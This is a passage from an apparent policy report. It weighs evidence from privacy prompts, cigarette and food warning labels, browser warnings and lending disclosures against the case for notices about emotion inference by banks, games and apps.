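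People who are asked to share data may agree in exchange for a small reward, even if they are concerned about privacy. In a study co-written by the economist Susan Athey, researchers offered students a free pizza for three friends' email addresses, and an overwhelming majority accepted (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The researchers also warned regulators not to make protective choices more troublesome than the alternatives, since people readily give up some privacy to avoid hassle.

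### Apple's labels and tracking prompt

Apple has tried both information and active choice on the same phones. In December 2020, it began requiring privacy labels in the App Store. Users can scroll past these labels, which list the data an app collects, including data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites. From April 2021, an app that wanted to track people in this way also had to show a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". An app could not use the phone's advertising identifier unless the user tapped "Allow", and Apple barred apps from withholding features from people who refused.

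The labels seem to have had some effect. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (2021), Bian, Ma and Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. After an app's label appeared, its weekly iPhone downloads fell by about 14% relative to Android. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps that were easy to replace, as one would expect if shoppers were reading the labels and choosing other apps.

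This estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment. Developers had to add a label only when they next updated an app, so they had some control over the timing, and other changes at Apple could have affected downloads. The labels' accuracy also depends on the developers' honesty. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) found that some were inaccurate.

Apple's tracking prompt changed users' choices much more visibly. iPhone users had been able to limit tracking in their settings for years, but most had not done so. Once the prompt appeared, fewer than half of users allowed tracking by most estimates, although the figures vary by app, country and counting method. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year.

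Refusing permission did not always stop the tracking. Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the prompt. Apple had cut off access to the advertising identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and some worked out an identifier from other details of the phone. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, a 2023 paper by Bian and colleagues, offers some evidence that the prompt still reduced harm. It found that after the prompt arrived, complaints about financial fraud fell more in areas where more people used iPhones. The study is useful because few studies of privacy measures look at harm, but areas with many iPhones differ from others in ways that could also affect fraud.

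The labels had already disclosed tracking for four months when the prompt arrived, which suggests that people responded to the active choice rather than to new information. But people who had installed an app before 2021 may never have seen its label. The two measures are also hard to compare, because someone who disliked a label had to give up the app, while someone who disliked the prompt could tap a button and keep it. With the prompt, Apple made three changes at once: it asked people directly, made "no tracking" the default and let them refuse without losing the app. The experiments on banners and log-ins suggest that the direct question and the default accounted for much of the effect, but Apple's figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

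### When the data come from a face or a voice

Apple could enforce its prompt because it controlled the advertising identifier and could withhold it from an app. There is no comparable control over emotion estimates. An app may need permission to use the microphone, but someone who wants to make a call has to grant it. After that, the phone cannot easily detect whether the company receiving the call is also scoring the caller for anger. Software that reads typed messages needs no permission from the phone. A prompt about emotion inference would therefore rely on the company to stop when people refuse, and some app makers found ways to keep tracking users even when Apple was trying to prevent it.

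People also have fewer ways to withhold information from emotion inference. The students in Acquisti's account could choose not to mention the exam they had cheated in, but a caller who leaves out a fact still reveals pitch and pace by speaking. For most people, the only reliable protection is to have the analysis switched off or to avoid the service.

The consequences of refusing may therefore matter more than anything in the notice. Apple forbids apps from punishing people who refuse, but the EU's notice duty includes no such rule. If a bank asked callers to accept emotion analysis or hang up, they would formally have an active choice, but nearly everyone would accept. Letting callers continue without the analysis, as Budapest Bank could have done, would make the bank's case much more like Apple's.

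One person's choice can also expose other people, as when the students traded their friends' addresses for pizza. The owner of a speaker that listens for mood may tap "Allow" on behalf of children and visitors who never see the screen. This was less of a problem for Apple's prompt, since most people do not share their phones.

People may also be unable to judge the risk when they decide whether to share data. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people who say they value privacy but share their data are responding to uncertainty about what will happen to it, not contradicting themselves. Cofone defends the right to be forgotten on the grounds that people should be able to reconsider once the risks become clearer. This argument is especially strong for voice recordings. Someone who let a company record calls in 2020 could not have known what software would extract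 from them in 2026, and a right to have the recordings deleted would help that person more than a clearer notice on the day of the call.

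## Warning labels on cigarettes, food and web browsers

Most privacy notices change little, but researchers have measured clear effects from warnings on cigarette packs, food packaging and dangerous websites. These are among the best results for any kind of disclosure. These warnings worked in different ways, only some of which could apply to a notice about emotion inference.

### Pictures on cigarette packs

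*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-week randomised trial with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought their own cigarettes to weekly visits, where staff stuck warnings on the packs. Half got the standard US text warning on the side of the pack, and the other half got a picture of the damage smoking does, with a short text, on the top half of the front and back.

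During the trial, 40% of smokers given picture warnings stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. The pictures led to about one extra quit attempt for every 17 smokers and one extra smoke-free week for every 53. The second figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

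The pictures did not raise smokers' ratings of how likely smoking was to harm them, which averaged 3.4 out of 5 in both groups. But the smokers with pictures felt more fear, and they thought and talked about the warning more (1.8 conversations a week against 1.2). Brewer and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day might see the warning 600 times a month. The pictures seem to have worked by reminding smokers, as they reached for a cigarette, of a danger they already accepted.

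The effect did not differ detectably by income or education, and more than half of the participants had low incomes. This is encouraging for vulnerable users, since a picture can work on someone who would struggle to read a paragraph. However, smokers reported their own quit attempts, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The new warnings were also larger and more prominent than the old ones, which may explain part of the effect.

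Later evidence on quitting is mixed. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, studied 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants bought cigarettes from the researchers' website in ordinary packs, blank packs or packs with Australian warning pictures, such as a gangrenous foot. The pictures made people enjoy their cigarettes less and think about quitting more often, but had little effect on their smoking. At the end, 5.5% of the picture group and 4.7% of the ordinary-pack group had gone 30 days without smoking. Those who still smoked had cut down by about two cigarettes a day in all three groups. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body produces from nicotine, showed no difference either.

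This trial does not contradict the first one, because it was too small to detect an effect as modest as the one Brewer and colleagues found, and many participants continued to get a large share of their cigarettes elsewhere. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of Canadian data in which smoking fell after pictures appeared, and an analysis of 60 countries that found no such link. *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-week trial of 1,029 adults in which people who saw pictures reported more quitting behaviours than those who saw text, but these results were again self-reported. There is good evidence that pictures lead more smokers to try to quit, and weaker evidence that more of them succeed.

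### Black octagons on food in Chile

Since 2016, Chile has required black octagonal labels on packaged food and drinks that are high in calories or in added sugar, salt or saturated fat. The government tightened the limits in three phases. *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* gives the sugar limit for solid food as 22.5 grams per 100 grams in the first phase and 15 grams in the second.

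*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that consumers reduced their intake of sugar by 9% and of calories by 6%. Warning labels may not have caused all of this, because the same law restricted the marketing of labelled products to children and banned their sale in schools.

Part of the change came from shoppers. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that people moved from labelled products to unlabelled ones, mostly when they had wrongly believed that the labelled product was healthy. Shoppers learn more from a label on a cereal with a wholesome image than from one on a chocolate bar, which they already know is unhealthy. The 2025 study also found that people tended to switch within a category, for example from one cereal to another, rather than give up the category.

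Manufacturers also changed their recipes. Barahona and colleagues found substantial reformulation, with products clustered at the thresholds, consistent with companies removing just enough sugar to avoid a label. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* compared thousands of products from before the law with thousands on sale in early 2017 and found that the share exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%. The response varied between food categories, which Barahona and colleagues think reflects differences in the cost of reformulation. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* also attributes the fall in purchases of sugar, salt and calories to both reformulation and changes in consumers' choices.

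This is the clearest example of a discloser response. Suppose a cereal has 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If a label persuades one buyer in ten to switch to a cereal with 12 grams, average sugar falls by 5%, but the other nine get no benefit. If the manufacturer cuts the sugar to 22 grams to avoid the label, everyone who eats the cereal gets about 8% less, including children who cannot read. However, a manufacturer just below the limit has no reason to cut further.

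Labels that only give a number have a smaller effect. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review published by Cochrane, a health research organisation. Across 25 studies, calorie labels reduced the calories people selected or bought by an average of 1.8%. That is 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, or about two almonds (Food Manufacture, *Calorie labels result in ‘modest’ consumption reduction*, 2025). Clarke and colleagues think even this could matter across a whole population.

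The Chilean figures are not directly comparable with those in the Cochrane review, because they include the effects of changes in recipes and marketing, which the review did not assess. But shoppers reading a calorie count have to decide for themselves whether 600 is a lot, whereas an octagon marks the food as high in calories. A notice that software is analysing someone's emotions is less informative than either label, since it contains neither a number nor a judgement. If it changed people's choices at all, an effect of one or two per cent would be more realistic than one of nine.

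### Security warnings in web browsers

A web browser sometimes covers the whole screen with a warning before it opens a page. It may do this because the site is on a list of those that spread malicious software (malware) or impersonate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). An SSL warning means the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site. The cause may be an attack, but it is often a mistake in setting up a harmless site.

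Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what people did after more than 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's malware warning stopped more than nine in ten attempted visits. Earlier laboratory studies had found security warnings much less effective. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue past the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Artificial experiments can therefore make a warning seem less effective than it is, as well as more effective.

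Design explains only part of the difference between the two SSL warnings. Chrome did not let people bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a site, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. The number of clicks probably mattered little. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but more people got past Chrome's.

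A later experiment separated the effect of the words from the effect of the layout. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in plain language and redesigned it. A bright blue button took people away from the site, while those who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" to see the link. In June and July 2014, the researchers randomly assigned different versions of the warning to people using early releases of Chrome.

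| Text | Design | Stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

Changing only the wording of the browser warning made almost no difference, but the new design raised the share of warnings that people obeyed by about 26 percentage points. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

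The new text did little to improve people's understanding of the warning. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email, and offered two possible answers. Only 49% of those who saw the new text chose correctly, compared with 38% for the old text, and random guessing would have given 50%. The design protected people even if they didn't understand the threat. In the six steps from notice to protection, a recommended choice that is easy to take can make up for a failure at the third step.

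This works only if the screen's designer knows which choice is safer and wants people to take it. The German cookie banners used the same technique, a highlighted button, to get more people to accept tracking.

Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings and never opened the "Technical Details" on Firefox's. This suggests that if a notice announces emotion analysis in one sentence and leaves the reasons and the right to object in a linked document, few people will open the document.

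### How repetition weakens a warning

People pay less attention to a message they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Akhawe and Felt found signs of it in Chrome. People clicked through the most common kind of SSL error faster than a rarer one, and more often (82% of the time, compared with 57%). However, some may have been returning to a site they had good reason to trust.

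A field experiment with 102 American students gives stronger evidence. For three weeks, they downloaded and ranked phone apps and saw about five permission screens a day. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. Among students whose screens always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose screens kept changing in appearance, the share fell only to 76%.

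Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. The same could happen with emotion inference, since a caller who ignores a notice will rarely find out whether the analysis harmed them.

Warnings that appear less often keep more of their effect. Felt and colleagues report that most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, and that people still obeyed 61% of the redesigned warnings several months after the redesign's release. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 people about real warnings as they appeared. People had many reasons for ignoring the warnings, and habituation was not a dominant one.

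Cigarette warnings also lose some of their impact over time, even those with shocking pictures. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes a study of smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States that found this decline for both text and picture warnings. Canada's warnings kept more of their impact than Britain's.

Browser makers have dealt with the problem partly by showing fewer warnings. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) tested six policies on how long a browser should remember that someone had dismissed an SSL warning. If the browser forgets immediately, people see the same false alarm repeatedly and stop trusting the warnings, but if it never forgets, one mistaken dismissal becomes permanent. Emotion inference raises the same trade-off when a company monitors someone for months.

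A bank that plays the same message before every call is worse off than a browser maker, because it has no harmless calls where it could skip the message. The same is true of a companion chatbot's reminder every three hours or a pop-up on every targeted advertisement.

### How well the comparison fits emotion inference

The successful warnings had four advantages, though not every case had all four. The table compares these warnings with a notice that a bank might play to callers.

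| | Cigarettes | Food in Chile | Browsers | Emotion analysis of bank calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Disease | Too much sugar, salt or fat | Stolen passwords or an infected computer | Disputed, and hard for the caller to see |
| Timing | When the smoker reaches for a cigarette | When the shopper picks a product | Before the page opens | At the start of the call |
| Alternative | Giving up, which is very hard | A similar product on the same shelf | Leaving the site, which is usually easy | Often none |
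| Resistance to habituation | Vivid pictures, but seen many times a day | Many products carry no label | Most people seldom see one | The same words on every call |

The cigarette trials suggest that a warning's effect depends heavily on how easy the alternative is. The pictures met most of the other conditions, but they led only about two more smokers in every hundred to go a week without cigarettes. The browser redesign led people to abandon about 27 more risky visits in every hundred, which took only the press of a button. These outcomes are too different to compare precisely, but the warning that was easiest to follow had by far the largest effect.

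#### The missing picture

No photograph could show the harm of emotion inference as clearly as a diseased lung shows the harm of smoking. A caller may lose a better offer because software judged them anxious, but they will never see that offer. Another caller may come to no harm, or even get a quicker response to a complaint. A regulator that wanted a frightening warning would have to choose among possible harms without knowing how often any of them occurs. Even with strong evidence that smoking is harmful, the US government faced a legal fight over its picture warnings. In 2012 an appeals court ruled against nine of them because, in its view, the government had no evidence that they reduced smoking.

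A notice of emotion inference has one advantage over a cigarette warning, because it gives people new information. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but most people do not know that software may be scoring their mood. The Chilean labels also worked best when they corrected a mistaken belief. But Chilean shoppers already thought sugar was bad for them, and needed only to learn which products had too much of it. People new to emotion inference have to learn that it is happening and also decide whether it matters. Most people dislike the idea, which may help, but people who dislike it do not always object.

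Warnings on social media would be a useful comparison, because the harms of social media are also disputed and many users would see the warnings every day. Several American states have passed laws requiring them. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether they change how much time people spend there.

#### The missing alternative

Chilean shoppers who saw an octagonal warning label on a cereal could pick another one. A parent choosing a toy can do much the same if the shop sells a similar toy that does not infer emotions. A label on the box could then work quite well, especially if the parent had assumed that the toy only played songs. It would work less well if every talking toy inferred emotions, because most Chilean shoppers did not give up a whole category of food because of the labels.

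Callers, commuters and employees seldom have a similar alternative. Their equivalent of the browser's blue button would be an option to use the same service without emotion analysis, and only the organisation running the analysis can provide it.

The organisation that uses emotion inference usually also writes the notice about it. A browser maker, by contrast, gains nothing when someone visits a phishing site, so it has good reason to make its warning effective. The Chilean government designed the octagonal food labels, and the researchers in the cigarette trials chose pictures that tobacco companies would not have chosen. Under the EU's rules, a bank that wants to analyse its callers' voices decides how to tell them. It can't hide the notice, but it has no reason to want them to act on it.

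#### What reformulation would mean

For people who ignore labels, the strongest effect in Chile was that companies changed the food itself. A duty to disclose emotion inference could have a similar effect if companies dropped the practice to avoid the notice, but much depends on when the law requires one. Chile's limits apply directly to what causes the harm, so a company that wants its cereal below the sugar limit has to remove some sugar.

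The EU's notice duty depends instead on the kind of data a system uses, so a call centre can escape it by analysing transcripts rather than voices. If many companies did this, notices would become rarer, as octagons did in Chile, without any reduction in emotion inference. A duty that depended on how a company uses the inferred emotion, for example to set prices or choose advertisements, would be closer to the sugar limit, because the company could escape the notice only by giving up that use.

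## Disclosure to borrowers and to clients of conflicted advisers

A bank that tells callers about emotion analysis would usually prefer that they not act on the information. Lenders and commission-paid advisers have similar motives when they disclose their prices and conflicts of interest, as laws have long required. Researchers have measured the monetary effects of lending disclosures, sometimes across millions of accounts. In two cases they could also compare a disclosure with a direct limit on what firms may do, which nobody seems to have done for emotion inference.

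### Credit card statements and credit card fees

The US CARD Act of 2009 introduced both disclosure requirements and limits on fees. From February 2010, credit card statements had to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months, and the total cost of each option. Banks could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if the customers had opted in to such fees. From August 2010, banks generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 for a repeated one.

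In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US card-issuing banks. The Act took effect just after the financial crisis, so comparing accounts before and after would have mixed its effects with those of the economy. But the Act did not cover small business cards, which the same banks issued to people who were personally liable for the debt. Fees and interest on the two kinds of card had moved together before the Act, so the researchers estimated its effect as the change on consumer cards minus the change on business cards. They measured the effect of the fee rules by the fees people paid, and the effect of the disclosure by how many people paid close to the 36-month amount.

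Fees for exceeding the credit limit fell almost to zero. Banks still approved many purchases over the limit but stopped charging for them. Total fees fell by about $58 per account per year for customers with credit scores below 660, roughly the bottom 30% of accounts, and by about $8 for everyone else. Across all US credit cards, the reduction comes to $11.9 billion a year. Banks had warned that they would have to raise other charges, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of higher interest or less credit. Their best estimate was that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest, though they could not rule out a recovery of up to 61%.

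The disclosure had a much smaller effect than the fee rules. The share of account holders paying close to the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. These people might otherwise have paid more or less, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated a maximum saving by assuming they would have paid nothing. Paying 3.7% of a $2,957 balance at 21.7% interest saves about $2 a month, or $24 a year. Nationally, the saving is at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of the saving from the fee rules.

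This maximum is probably too low, because it ignores how savings build up when someone pays extra every month. By a rough calculation, a person who did so for a year would save about $150, not $24. Even then, the fee rules would have saved more than 30 times as much as the disclosure. Many people who bank online also rarely open their statements, so they often didn't see the disclosure.

ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, cites an analysis in which some customers who had been clearing their balance in full began to pay less after the three-year figure appeared. They may have taken the figure as a recommendation.

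The rule on exceeding the credit limit still let customers opt in to the fees. A similar American rule for overdrafts on bank accounts met much more resistance. ASIC and AFM describe how banks put opt-in buttons on cash machines, telephoned likely customers and gave overdrafts names such as "account protector". One possible reason is that the CARD Act also capped the fee for exceeding a credit limit at the amount by which the customer had exceeded it, so banks had less to gain from persuading people to opt in. A company that profits from emotion inference might likewise work hard to get people to switch it back on.

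Agarwal and colleagues argue that fee limits can lower customers' total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fees. Otherwise, banks would raise another price to compensate. Users probably overlook emotion inference too, since most people do not know about it. Their inattention makes a notice less likely to work but does not weaken a limit on what the company may do.

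### Payday borrowers who saw the cost in dollars

A payday loan is a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with an American lender that charged a fee of $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed. Many borrowers renewed the loan repeatedly and paid the fee each time. The law already required the lender to state the annual percentage rate (APR), which was usually above 400%.

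Seventy-seven of the lender's shops in 11 states handed out cash in envelopes with different messages in 2008. The researchers randomly assigned messages to each shop and day, then followed 1,441 borrowers through the lender's records for about four months. Borrowers received the envelope after they had agreed to the loan, so the experiment measured the effect on later borrowing. Borrowers in the control group, who received an ordinary envelope, took out a loan in 54% of the pay periods that followed and borrowed an average of $235 per period.

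| Message on the envelope | Change in the chance of borrowing, per pay period | Change in the average amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| A $300 loan costs $45 in fees for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card | −5.9 percentage points | −$55 |
| The APR is 443%, compared with 16% on a credit card, 18% on a car loan and 10% on a subprime mortgage | −3.5 points (not significant) | −$38 |
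| How many times people typically renew a loan | −3.7 points (not significant) | −$28 |

The dollar message reduced the chance of borrowing by about 11%. It was the only one of the three messages with a consistently significant effect on whether people borrowed, but the experiment could not show that it worked better than the other two. A savings planner that some borrowers also received did not reduce borrowing.

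The dollar message may have worked because borrowers underestimated the fees on longer loans. In a telephone survey, most of those who gave an answer thought that borrowing $300 for three months would cost $45 to $51, which is the fee for a single pay period. The message added up the fees and compared the total with the cost of a familiar product. The effect was smaller in the first pay period than in the second, probably because people needed to save before they could stop borrowing.

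Borrowers without a college degree responded to the dollar message more than graduates did, which is encouraging because disclosure often seems to help educated people most. But Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a commentary on the experiment, reports that the effects were limited to people who borrowed a relatively small share of their income. Those who borrowed a larger share may not have responded because they were already trapped in debt.

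Only about a fifth of the borrowers staff asked agreed to take part. The records covered one lender, so some borrowers might have gone to another shop instead, but the dollar message worked about as well in areas with few or no competing lenders. Bertrand and Morse did not claim that borrowing less always left people better off, since some may have needed the money for a car repair or medical care.

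### The payday notice becomes law in Texas

In January 2012, Texas began requiring lenders to give customers a notice that combined all three messages before every payday loan. In *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, Wang and Burke (2021) compared lending in Texas with lending in other states. Loan volume fell by 13% and stayed lower for at least the first six months. Every demographic group they examined borrowed less, and prices did not rise. This is unusually good evidence that a legally required notice can work as well as one tested in an experiment, even when the firms that give it have an interest in selling the loan.

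Austin and Dallas also limited the loans themselves. Lenders could not lend more than 20% of a borrower's gross monthly income, and borrowers had to repay a quarter of the original loan each time they renewed it. Lending volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. The limits took effect on the same day as the notice, but lenders ignored them until enforcement began, four months later in Austin and five and a half months later in Dallas.

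| | Effect of the disclosure | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | At most $57 million a year saved, by the researchers' estimate | $11.9 billion a year saved |
| Texas payday loans | Loan volume down 13% | Loan volume down 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas |

The restrictions had larger effects in both cases, but the gap was much wider for credit cards. People saw the payday notice as they applied for a loan, and it gave them a reason not to take it. The credit card figures arrived on a statement after people had spent the money, when a customer short of cash could do little in response.

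Less borrowing does not necessarily mean less harm. Some people may have turned to friends, and others may have gone without something they needed. *Payday and Auto Title Lending in Texas* (2023), a report by the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, uses state data to cover payday loans together with loans secured on the borrower's car. Between 2012 and 2015, total fees rose by 34% even though the value of new loans fell by 9%. Instalment lending more than doubled and was a major cause of the higher fees. The figures include no comparison group, so they do not show that the notice caused the shift.

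### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they earn more by recommending something worse for the client. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. Clients who know about a commission should trust the advice less and so be harmed less by it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that clients generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should, even after the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest. It also found that advisers who disclosed a conflict could give more biased advice than those who did not. One explanation is moral licensing, where people who have done something honest feel freer to act selfishly afterwards. Another is strategic exaggeration, where advisers expect clients to discount the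 advice and inflate it to compensate.

Disclosure helps only if the client's extra discount is larger than the adviser's extra exaggeration. Suppose an adviser inflates the value of an investment by $1,000 without disclosure and by $1,600 with it. If the disclosure leads the client to take off $400, the client overvalues the investment by $1,200 instead of $1,000. In this invented example, the client becomes more sceptical but still ends up worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, later examined moral licensing and strategic exaggeration in separate studies and concluded that both can make advice more biased.

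Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on this. In the first, 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh played a game with two lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. One person in each pair, the adviser, recommended a lottery, and the other chose one while the adviser watched. Some advisers won a prize whatever their partner chose, and 93% of their partners chose A. The other advisers could win a prize only if their partner chose B. Of their partners, 42% chose B when the adviser did not disclose this, and 76% chose B when the adviser did.

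After the disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the "panhandler effect", after the pressure people feel when a beggar asks them for money. The disclosure ended, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B", which may have sounded like a request. Advisers pushing B harder cannot fully explain why more people chose it, because even among people whose adviser recommended B, the share who chose it rose from 53% to 81% with disclosure. People were also not following an expert, because they and their advisers had the same information about the prizes.

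*Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes a second kind of pressure. A client who rejects advice just after hearing about a commission may worry that they are accusing the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure persisted whether disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small.

### When the pressure eases

Sah and colleagues found four conditions that reduced the pressure to comply:

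- someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict;
- the adviser and the client did not both know that the client had been told;
- the client could change their mind later;
- the client could decide in private.

A cooling-off period is a legal version of the third condition. It removes the pressure of the meeting, but the experiment with sponsored books showed that people may still not reconsider.

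The lottery prizes were worth $20 at most, and clients with their savings at stake may be less polite. Real advisers also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy tested the effect of reputation in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, using advisers who advised clients on the value of jars of coins and had a reason to exaggerate. They warn that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

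Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory results on whether disclosure backfires are mixed, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, whereas a biased adviser in medicine may be sincere. Their assessment is not independent, because Cain also co-authored the original experiments. It is reasonable to conclude that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does.

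### What financial regulators concluded

ASIC and AFM collected case studies from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and concluded that disclosure is necessary but often not enough to protect consumers. ASIC was blunter when it published the report, saying it was time to stop relying on disclosure as the default protection. Both regulators still thought disclosure could help journalists, competitors and regulators, and give customers a record to use in disputes. They cautioned that no single case study could be generalised.

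Awareness of a warning can be a misleading measure of its effect. Credit advertisements in the Netherlands must carry the words "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". The AFM called the warning a success in 2009 because more than 80% of the population could recite it within six months. By 2016, researchers had tested the warning and found no effect on how often people clicked on advertisements, how they browsed or what they chose when asking for a quote.

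Australian payday lenders must also give borrowers a warning that mentions cheaper alternatives. Researchers interviewed 20 people who had taken out such loans, and most already understood the costs and their options. They borrowed because they needed money urgently, had few choices and found the loans convenient. One said, "I'd be on the streets, homeless, if I didn't have this option." The interviews are consistent with the Texas results, because a notice can reduce lending by 13% and still fail to help most borrowers.

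Official wording can give people false confidence. The AFM checks that an investment prospectus is complete, consistent and clear before approving it, but does not check whether it is true. In 2012, a third of investors thought approval meant the information was correct, and by 2016 this had risen to 43% of retail investors. A notice saying "our emotion recognition complies with the EU AI Act" could mislead people in the same way, especially before the Act's accuracy requirements apply.

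British regulators found that a warning can also distract people. In simulated social media feeds, adding a mandatory risk warning to short promotional messages made people less likely to look for more information, less able to understand the risks, and more likely to choose unsuitable products.

### If a company says "we read your emotions to serve you better"

The sentence discloses the analysis but not a conflict of interest. A customer might hear only an offer of better service. Even if the company also uses the analysis to sell more expensive products, the customer has no reason to distrust its recommendations. The experiments on conflicted advisers are therefore more relevant to a more explicit version, such as "we read your emotions, and our staff earn more if you buy".

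Customers who hear a disclosure from a salesperson might trust the advice less but find it harder to refuse. A recorded disclosure would probably create less pressure, since nobody is waiting for an answer. A companion chatbot could create pressure more like a salesperson's, because users who have grown attached to it might feel guilty about refusing. No experiment seems to have tested this.

The people who set the software's sales targets might feel morally licensed by disclosure, although the software itself would not. A manager who knows that every caller has heard a notice may feel more comfortable making worse offers to anxious customers. A company could also produce something like strategic exaggeration unintentionally, because a system that adjusts its messages to maximise sales might learn to use more forceful ones if the notice made customers more resistant.

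The payday experiment suggests that the sentence is also weak because it gives customers no cost and nothing to compare it with. A message closer to the successful envelope would be "customers we score as anxious pay an average of $90 more a year than customers we do not score". Usually only the company would have the data to calculate this figure, and it would have little reason to do so unless the law required it. Some harms, such as a child's distress, cannot sensibly be priced. A customer who urgently needed a loan might also still borrow after reading a very clear message, as the most indebted payday borrowers did.

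The credit card results suggest that a rule against using emotion scores to set prices could protect far more people than a notice disclosing them. Such a rule would also harm customers less than a ban on payday loans, which could leave some of them without money in an emergency. But the CARD Act applied to fees that banks had to record, and regulators collected monthly account data from the largest banks, whereas emotion scores don't appear on a customer's bill. Lenders in Austin and Dallas ignored visible limits until officials enforced them, so a limit on emotion-based pricing would do little unless regulators could see both the scores and the offers that followed.

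## Which disclosure designs would protect vulnerable users

The European Commission's suggested pop-up for computer games is a good starting point for comparing disclosure designs, because children and people in distress play games as well as confident adults. Suppose that a free racing game uses the player's camera to estimate frustration and offers to sell them a faster car when they seem most frustrated. The pop-up at launch mentions the face recording and the emotions but not the offers, and a player who objects has to close the game. The harm is that players spend money at a bad moment and later regret it.

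### How many players the pop-up would protect

The table gives a probability for each of the six steps from notice to protection, assuming the player has completed the earlier ones. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Average adult | Twelve-year-old | Adult in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pop-up reaches the player | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The player notices it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
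| The player understands it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The player thinks it matters | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The player has an acceptable alternative | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The player takes it and the harm falls | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Share protected** | **7.3%** | **0.5%** | **0.8%** |

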